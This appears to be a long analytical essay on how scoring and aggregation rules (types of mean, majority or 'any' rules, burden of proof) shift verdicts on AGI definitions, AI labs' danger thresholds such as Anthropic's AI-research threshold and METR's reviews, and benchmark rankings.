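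Another reply to the weakest-link argument is that something outside the model can supply what it lacks. A long context window, which lets a model take in more text at once, can stand in for memory, and a search engine can stand in for reliable recall. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that a harness can help a model with a short context window complete a long task by summarizing as it goes. A person can also remind the model what happened last week. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay on what would count as the arrival of AGI, 吴 (2026) argues that memory, tools and software can be parts of an intelligent system, since AI in practical use never runs without them.

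Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They say a huge context window takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that search retrieves facts without giving the model experience of its own.

How much this changes the overall score again depends on which mean is used. Suppose a grader gave GPT-5 half marks for memory storage because it can keep notes, and full marks for avoiding hallucinations because it can look things up. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 66 percent, and its geometric mean from 0 to 61 percent.

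Excluding aids such as notes and search is defensible in a definition of what a mind can do, though people also keep diaries and look things up. An employer has no reason to exclude them. If the model does the work with these aids, it doesn't matter to the employer whether it could have done so without them, and if the aids fail after three weeks, the employer will see that in the work.

The choice of mean greatly affects whether GPT-5 counts as halfway to AGI, but it matters less for a nearly perfect model. Khoja sets the threshold for AGI at a score above 95 percent. With ten equally weighted domains, a model can pass only if it scores above 50 percent in every domain, because one score of 50 limits the arithmetic mean to 95 even if the other nine are perfect. The geometric mean of those scores is 93 and the harmonic mean is 91. With a threshold of 90 percent, by contrast, the forgetful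 colleague, with nine perfect domains and one at zero, would pass on the arithmetic mean but score zero on the other two.

In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

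No official score exists for those newer models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the 2025 results in November. The 57 percent figure is the score of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so quoting it as the state of AI leaves out the newer models.

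### "Most economically valuable work"

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, contains no numbers. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 divides this into three conditions: the system must cover a broad range of work, do it better than people, and act with a high degree of autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues do not clearly require the third. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that their definition leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted.

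"Most" is a majority rule, but the charter does not specify whether it applies to tasks, occupations, working hours or wages. Suppose that office work employs 40 percent of a country's workers and earns 60 percent of its wages, and that AI outperforms people at all office work but at no other work. AI then outperforms people at most of the valuable work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

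The economic value of work also changes when machines take it over. If competition from AI cuts the price of office work by 80 percent and nothing else changes, office work falls from 60 percent of the total value to 23 percent. AI that had reached the milestone at the old prices would then miss it without having lost any ability. A usable definition would have to fix the prices at some date, along with the human workers who serve as the baseline.

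For several years this vagueness had financial stakes, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end, at least in part, once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to make the term precise. According to documents reported in 2024, their 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures something else; Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone also generates billions of dollars.

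In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. It would also have ended revenue sharing, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The companies therefore had opposing interests in the decision, which is a good reason to have outsiders make it.

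A panel also needs an aggregation rule, however, and the terms that Willison quotes give neither the number of experts nor the majority required. If five experts each had an independent 40 percent chance of being persuaded, the probability that at least one would say yes would be 92 percent, compared with 32 percent for a majority and 1 percent for all five.

The panel probably has nothing left to decide. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition and the process were unchanged. New terms on April 27 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive license through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that fixed dates have replaced it.

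### Several tests at once

Other proposals combine several tests instead of relying on a single definition. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks for a forecast about AI at the end of 2027. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the two would take success on at least eight as strong evidence that an AI is general.

This is a counting rule with k = 8 and n = 10, and the choice of k has a large effect on the forecast. If AI has an 80 percent chance of completing each task by the deadline, independently of the others, the chance of at least six successes is 97 percent, of at least eight 68 percent, and of all ten 11 percent. The tasks' outcomes are likely to be somewhat correlated, which would bring these figures closer together. Allowing two failures is sensible because one badly designed task could otherwise prevent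 the milestone from ever counting as reached, but it also lets an AI pass without completing the two hardest tasks.

AGI Society also warns against combining the successes of different systems. Around the time of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model found the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. Crediting Astra with both achievements would apply an "any" rule across OpenAI's models, so that a success by any one of them would count for Astra, but a claim that one system is general requires that system to pass.

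A Huxiu article lists six evaluations that lead to six different conclusions. It argues that the dispute itself proves AGI has not arrived, since a system that had truly reached AGI would end the argument. This rule requires unanimous agreement among people who use different definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the value of the work it can do, while Chollet defines it by how efficiently it learns. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other, so the argument could go on long after one of the milestones had been reached.

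Even careful experts can give inconsistent forecasts when one question asks about tasks and another about occupations. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Futures of Intelligence, 2026) summarizes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines doing all tasks was roughly seventy years earlier than the median date for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. Perhaps the word "occupation" made researchers think of responsibility, trust and dealing with people, which they would not have listed as tasks. The dates are now mostly of historical interest, but people could have quoted the same survey to make AGI sound either near or remote.

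## Whether a model has crossed a laboratory's danger threshold

A company that would gladly announce AGI may prefer to find that its model has not yet reached a dangerous ability. The leading AI laboratories have published policies that list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or greatly speeding up AI research, and the precautions they will take once a model has them. If a laboratory finds that a model has crossed one of these thresholds, it may have to tighten security, block some of the model's answers, submit to outside review or delay the release. The laboratory also runs most of the tests, decides how to combine the results and announces the conclusion.

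A laboratory sometimes has an incentive to say that a model has crossed the danger threshold. Wrongly clearing the model risks a disaster, and warning that it could be dangerous also advertises how capable it is.

### Catching a danger and ruling it out

Suppose a laboratory has five tests for a dangerous ability. Each test raises an alarm for 80 percent of the models that have the ability and for 10 percent of those that don't, and the tests make their mistakes independently. The laboratory has to choose how many alarms there must be before it treats a model as dangerous.

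| Alarms needed | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one ("any") | 99.97% | 41% |
| At least three (majority) | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

The majority rule makes the fewest mistakes if dangerous and harmless models are equally common. But missing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a harmless one. If it is more than about seven times as bad, the "any" rule is better here. Real tests tend to make the same mistakes, so the results of the three rules differ less.

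A laboratory also has to decide what to do when the results are inconclusive. It can act only if the evidence shows that the model has the ability, or it can act unless the evidence rules the ability out. Suppose the tests leave a 30 percent chance that a model has the ability. A laboratory that acts only when the chance is above 50 percent will say the model has not crossed the threshold, while one that acts unless the chance is below 5 percent will treat the same model as dangerous.

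Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. The burden of proof can matter more than the counting rule, because the results for a model that is hard to test will remain inconclusive however many tests are run.

### OpenAI's scorecard

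OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, and the overall rating was the highest of the four. It could release a model whose overall rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing one rated high or lower.

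In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall because it rated the model borderline medium for persuasion, though low in the other three categories. It based the persuasion rating on how AI-written text affected people's political opinions compared with text by professional writers. The AI's text was not more persuasive in aggregate, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons.

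An average over the four categories or a majority rule would have rated GPT-4o low. Within persuasion, the aggregate result and the count of comparisons also favored the human writers. The AI's three wins are hard to interpret without knowing how a win was defined. If a win is just a higher average effect, an AI exactly as persuasive as the writers would win at least three of 12 comparisons about 98 percent of the time. If a win is a difference that chance would produce only 5 percent of the time, the same AI would win three or more about 2 percent of the time.

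Taking the highest rating is sensible for danger, since being harmless at persuasion doesn't make a model safer in biology. OpenAI also lost little by following the rule in this case, because a medium rating did not stop it from releasing GPT-4o. A high rating would have stopped the release, and three wins out of 12 would then have been a much more contentious basis for the rating.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium ratings and the overall score, and it stopped tracking persuasion, so the result that decided GPT-4o's rating would no longer count. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's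 leadership, which makes the decision.

OpenAI uses three kinds of hacking test to help decide whether a model gets a High rating in cybersecurity. A model must excel at all three, but that isn't enough for the rating, because each test leaves out difficulties that real attackers face. The tests therefore work as an "all" rule that decides which models come up for judgment. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but would treat it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

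That decision is cautious, but it makes the rating harder to interpret. OpenAI may rate a model High because it has shown that the model has the ability or because it has not ruled the ability out. Anyone who treats High ratings as a record of what AI can do will count both cases as demonstrated abilities, and people who want to hear that AI is already dangerous have a reason to overlook that mistake.

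### Asking the staff

Anthropic's hardest decisions have been about models' ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up research could make every other danger arrive sooner. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for this ability into two, according to its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research work at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

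For each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes its tests. In 2025 these included automated tests on research tasks. If a model scored below a set level on one of them, Anthropic could be fairly confident that the model was not close to the threshold. Models then began to score above those levels. Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out that a model could do a researcher's whole job, although a high score did not show that it could. Anthropic turned to its employees, and by February 2026 it had acknowledged that ruling out the lower threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

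The table shows four of the surveys. Their wording changed slightly from one to the next.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 | None said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | At first, 11 called it unlikely within three months and 5 gave other answers |
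| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said it already could, and 4 saw an even chance within three months |

The survey about Opus 4.6 is the best documented, because METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons, saw Anthropic's unpublished questions for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic contacted the five people who did not answer "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

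One of the five had never said that the model was unlikely to qualify. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the model unlikely to qualify and one had not answered the question. Anthropic agreed to correct its report.

The result also depends on how many doubters it takes to block clearance. Under a majority rule, even the first answers clear Opus 4.6, by 11 to 5. If a single doubter can block clearance, the first answers don't clear it, and the result depends entirely on the follow-up conversations.

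Following up with only one side biases a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose that eight of 16 people think a model qualifies and eight think it doesn't, and that two on each side tick the wrong box. The first count is still 8 to 8 because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then talks only to those who ticked "qualifies", it corrects the two mistakes among them, and the count becomes 6 to 10. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

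METR objected more strongly to the answer options. The most skeptical one was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result, even though 40 percent is not a low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1 percent". It also thought the wording might have led people to give lower estimates, because the survey introduced the key question as one about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

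METR nevertheless agreed with the verdict. By the time of METR's review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating research in a dangerous field. METR's own tests also supported the verdict. So the verdict was probably right, but the survey was poor evidence for it, and a company that wanted to clear a more capable model could have used the same survey.

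METR (2026), which has run its own survey on AI use, calls surveys flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be out of reach. Their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Among Anthropic's 18 respondents, the median estimate was that Opus 4.5 doubled their productivity, while the mean estimate was that it more than tripled it.

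### What has to double

Doubling each researcher's productivity would not by itself meet Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole. The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic conceded that this could mean either that AI progress as a whole doubles in speed or that each researcher becomes twice as productive. In April it specified the first meaning and called the change a clarification.

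The two meanings can lead to different conclusions. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he noted that some colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. If he is right, Anthropic had passed the productivity version of its threshold by the summer, and possibly earlier.

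The current definition is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that either of two things is true:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

The second criterion has two conditions, and both must hold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The threshold is thus an "any" rule with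 an "all" rule inside it. The two conditions also have different standards of proof, since automation only has to be a plausible cause of a doubling that Anthropic must observe or expect.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of nine. At double the rate, the combined factor would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

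Anthropic had narrowed the definition again in July. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old speed, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this case does not count, because other obstacles could keep offsetting the help from AI, and the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but the company revised the threshold twice within four months while its models were approaching it, and both revisions excluded a reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach.

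The condition about what caused a model's gains had already mattered in the spring. Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so the jump did not count toward the threshold. It acknowledged that this attribution was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

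### Just under two

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again rated the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. The best automated tests had saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on ai.rud.is, found noticeably less conviction behind the rating than before.

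*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

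METR's argument is stronger. Anthropic's public statement was probably true, since a factor below two was slightly more likely than one above it. But the estimate was 1.97, with an uncertainty of several tenths in either direction, so the chance that the factor had passed two was not far below 50 percent. A reader of the public version would have guessed a much lower chance. Under a policy that requires the danger to be ruled out, the laboratory would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

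In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk is high.

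### Observed or expected

METR published that review together with a broader assessment of research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

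METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

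The estimate depends on which models go into it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Adding other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Across all the ways METR tried of analyzing the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

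The table applies different rules to METR's figures, with a cut-off of two.

| Rule | Figure | Has the rate doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | No |
| Best estimate, all developers' models | 1.4 | No |
| Best estimate, rounded to a whole number | 2 | Yes |
| Yes only if the whole interval is at least 2 | from 1.5 | No |
| Yes unless the whole interval is below 2 | up to 2.8 | Yes |

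Anthropic's definition is harder to satisfy than the first row suggests, because the rate must also be double what it would have been without AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and a fifth of the increase had other causes, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.6. This is a crude calculation from uncertain numbers, but it puts AI's effect further below the required doubling than the total increase suggests.

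On November 2, before METR published, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the filing, says that the company expected to reach the threshold soon, based on internal estimates and its expectations of future models, but had not found that any current model exceeded it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" instead of its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

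The verdict depended on the word "expect". If the policy had said only "observe", Anthropic could have answered no based on a best estimate of 1.9, and the Mythos 5.2 system card suggests that it would have. Because the policy said "observe or expect", Anthropic needed only to believe that the acceleration would continue a little further to answer yes. That was easy to believe because, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

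The wording also lets Anthropic choose when to say that it has crossed the threshold. The definition sets no deadline for the doubling and no probability that counts as expecting it. A forecast that progress will double next month would meet the definition, and a forecast for 2029 might too. This makes the November 2 position hard to understand, because a company that expects to expect a doubling soon already more or less expects one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

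"Expect" is still a reasonable word to use in a safety policy. Precautions take time to build, and if a company waits until it has measured a doubled rate over several generations of models, the rate may have doubled again. An expectation is also harder to evade, because a company can't get around it by pointing out that the latest estimate is 1.97. But outsiders can't check what a company expects, as they could check a measured rate if the company published the data.

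### What a "yes" cost Anthropic

By November, crossing the threshold required less of Anthropic than it once would have. Under the current policy, it triggers ambitious security research, comprehensive logging and analysis of internal AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behavior and stronger attempts by Anthropic to break its own safeguards, but these are mostly goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, says that crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic had launched the planned security projects by April.

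The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has fallen behind them. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Because reaching a threshold does not always require a delay, Anthropic has less motive to deny that it has reached one.

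Anthropic also had reasons to say that it had met the threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the original prospectus, concludes that having AI improve AI is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepts this would see meeting the threshold as good news. A company can also be sued if its prospectus leaves out something important, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention the acceleration whether or not it helped the share price. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic acted on these motives or sincerely changed its mind after METR's assessment.

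The difference between the company and its models still matters in practice. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In the system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The company's overall progress can therefore meet the threshold while it remains open whether any particular model makes the review compulsory. Anthropic sometimes invites outside reviews that the policy doesn't require, as it did with METR's.

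### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind uses two cut-offs to deal with the same problem. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. It also sets an alert threshold below each level for its tests. When a model passes the alert threshold, the company prepares a response and examines the model more closely, but does not say that the model has reached the critical level.

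In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company judged that the model was still below the critical level, but that a successor might reach it within months. An alert threshold lets a company act when it expects a model to reach the critical level, without declaring that one already has. This is clearer than Anthropic's use of a single threshold for both. However, it also lets a company leave one model after another between the two levels. Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, also passed the alert threshold and stayed below the critical level. The company must still judge separately whether a model has reached the critical level, so it has as much discretion over that decision as it would have had without the alert.

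### The case for judgment and the case against it

Anthropic explained why it preferred judgment when it abandoned prespecified tests in October 2024. It said that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or indicate danger long before a model is dangerous, and that the best tests change too often for a company's board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

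Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so under a rule that treated passing them as reaching the threshold, it would have counted as able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic and METR, using different evidence, both concluded that it couldn't. A survey of employees with a fixed majority rule would also have produced the right answer, but only because the question happened to be easy. When METR asked employees how likely they thought it was that the model could replace such a researcher, their answers were too coarse to tell.

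The critics' case is strongest where outsiders can't see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in November, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a list of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. METR's benchmark analysis is public and gives nearly the same answer, so Brinsa's complaint that the public got the verdict without the evidence is a little too harsh. But METR's judgment about causes and bottlenecks rests largely on material that outsiders can't examine.

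Judgment also gives a laboratory several chances to reach the answer it prefers. In 2026, Anthropic decided which employees to ask and whom to ask again, what "double" should refer to, whether a jump in ability was due to people or machines, and how to describe a factor of 1.97. Each decision is defensible, and most of them made it easier to conclude that the threshold had not been reached. But the company also gave METR access, let it publish its disagreement, and then declared the threshold met on evidence that Anthropic could have used to keep saying no. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot in August that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

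A formula would have removed some of this freedom but not the uncertainty. Anthropic could have got a definite yes or no by committing itself to one index, one set of models, one baseline period and a cut-off of two, but the factor could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the index, models and baseline it chose. OpenAI's framework has a numerical threshold of this kind for its Critical rating in self-improvement. AI must produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. None of METR's estimates for Anthropic comes close to a factor of five, so the answer in November would have been no by that standard.

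## When the choice of rule changes the verdict and when it does not

Each of the seven measures involved one choice that moved the verdict more than the others did.

| Question | Choice that mattered most | Verdicts | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many workers are in jobs at least half exposed to AI? | Weight on tasks that need extra software | 3%, 19% or 49% | Researchers, most of them at OpenAI |
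| Is AI's work as good as a professional's? | Kind of work tested | GPT-5.2: 70.9% or 2.5% | OpenAI for one test, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI for the other |
| How long a task can AI complete? | Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours or 70 minutes | METR |
| Does AI match people on ARC-AGI-3? | Harness | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% | ARC Prize Foundation, which published both |
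| Which model leads? | Tests and weights | Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of Astra, or level with it | Artificial Analysis |
| How close is GPT-5 to AGI? | Type of mean | 57% or 0% | The researchers who proposed the definition |
| Has Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold? | Whether an expected doubling counts | No or yes | Anthropic |

In four of the seven cases (exposure, time horizons, the AGI score and Anthropic's threshold), the verdict changed while the results stayed the same. In the other three, the results changed too. GPT-5.2 did different work in the two tests, Astra played in different software, and Artificial Analysis replaced several tests along with the weights. The rule alone can still decide the verdict in these cases. For example, whether Astra's 62.7 percent counts as reaching the milestone depends on the choice of human baseline.

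The organizations that set the rules had different stakes in the results. OpenAI built the test it used to declare its own model equal to experts, and Anthropic wrote the threshold it applied to itself. METR and the ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, rate other organizations' models.

Only the Artificial Analysis case is about which model comes first. The other six compare AI with a fixed mark, such as a human baseline, a working day or a doubled rate. This matters because benchmark authors who test whether their rule affects the results usually test whether it changes the order of the models.

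### Rankings that hardly move

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria per task, each weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. The researchers recalculated the ranking with equal weights, flatter weights (1, 2, 4 and 6) and steeper weights (1, 9, 25 and 100), and with each of six categories of criteria in turn counting three times as much. GPT-5.4 came first every time, and no model moved more than one place. The only two models that traded places had scored 53.6 and 53.2 percent.

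Other authors report similar results. In *ATLAS*, the test of long texts, the rankings under the arithmetic and geometric means had correlations of at least 0.995 with the ranking under the harmonic mean, and no model moved more than three places. Taking the minimum instead moved one model seven places. The test's coverage also had a large effect on the ranking, with 20 of the 26 models changing places when the longest texts grew from 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) to a million. In *FinTrace*, switching from the mean to the median only swapped the models in eighth and ninth place. In *HandWorldBench*, a test of AI-generated video of hands, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say the same model led under every rule they tried.

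Rankings are this stable mainly because a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most things. If model A scores higher than model B on every component, A ranks higher under any set of weights and any generalized mean.

In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven AI models each ran a simulated online clothing store for 30 to 45 days. The composite score weights business (growth in the store's assets) at 70 percent, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) at 20 percent and continuity (showing up for every shift) at 10 percent. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, one model is at least as good as the other on all three components. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order of only one pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

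The comparison with people is much less stable. Eleven people with experience in e-commerce ran the same store with the same tools.

| | Business | Reliability | Continuity | Composite | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.708 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 49% |

Let w be the weight on reliability, and keep continuity at 0.1, so that business gets 0.9 − w. The human lead is then

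0.092 × w − 0.015 × (0.9 − w) = 0.107w − 0.0135

which is zero at w = 0.126. With the official weight of 0.2, people lead by 0.008. If reliability counted for less than about an eighth of the total, DeepSeek would lead.

DeepSeek also leads on the pass rate, the share of runs that reach a cut-off set separately for each scenario. Human results varied more, so people had a higher average but reached the cut-off less often. Raghuvanshi and colleagues write that humans outscore every model, which is true of their composite. But for people, who were also allowed a retry, the researchers used one selected result per scenario, while for each model they averaged three attempts. That difference alone could account for a lead of 0.008.

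AI models tend to have similar strengths, which differ from people's. A claim that AI matches humans is therefore often more sensitive to how the tasks are weighted than a claim that one model beats another.

### Rankings that do move

The harmonic mean hardly mattered in *ATLAS*, which applies it to three broad categories, but it matters a great deal in SWE-fficiency, which applies it to 498 tasks. SWE-fficiency tests how well AI agents speed up existing software. Each task's score is the agent's speed-up divided by an expert's, so 1 means the agent matched the expert. In a harmonic mean, a task's influence is proportional to 1 divided by its score. The lowest score SWE-fficiency allows is 0.001, and a task with that score counts as much as 1,000 tasks on which the agent matched the expert.

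Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that the worst 10 of the 498 tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the weight, depending on the agent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a score of 0.00134 carried a third of the weight. Without that task, the agent's total score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34. If the agent left the program's speed unchanged, a score of 0.00134 would mean that the expert made it about 750 times faster. The rule can therefore give very large weight to tasks where the expert achieved the greatest speedups, even when the agent didn't make the program slower.

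Chen and colleagues also tried raising the floor to 0.5, so that a task with the worst possible score counts only twice as much as one on which the agent matched the expert. Six of the eight agents changed rank. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor, and a user who fears severe failures may want a harsh penalty. But under a harsh penalty, the ranking depends mostly on a handful of tasks.

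Rankings can also change when the leaders are close together. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares 14 models under ten defensible scoring rules. Five different models came first under at least one rule, and some of the leaders were only an answer or so apart. One rule excludes answers that hit a cap. Under that rule, two models each had 248 correct answers, but one had 12 answers excluded and the other had 4. The model with 12 exclusions got the higher percentage because its correct answers were divided by a smaller total.

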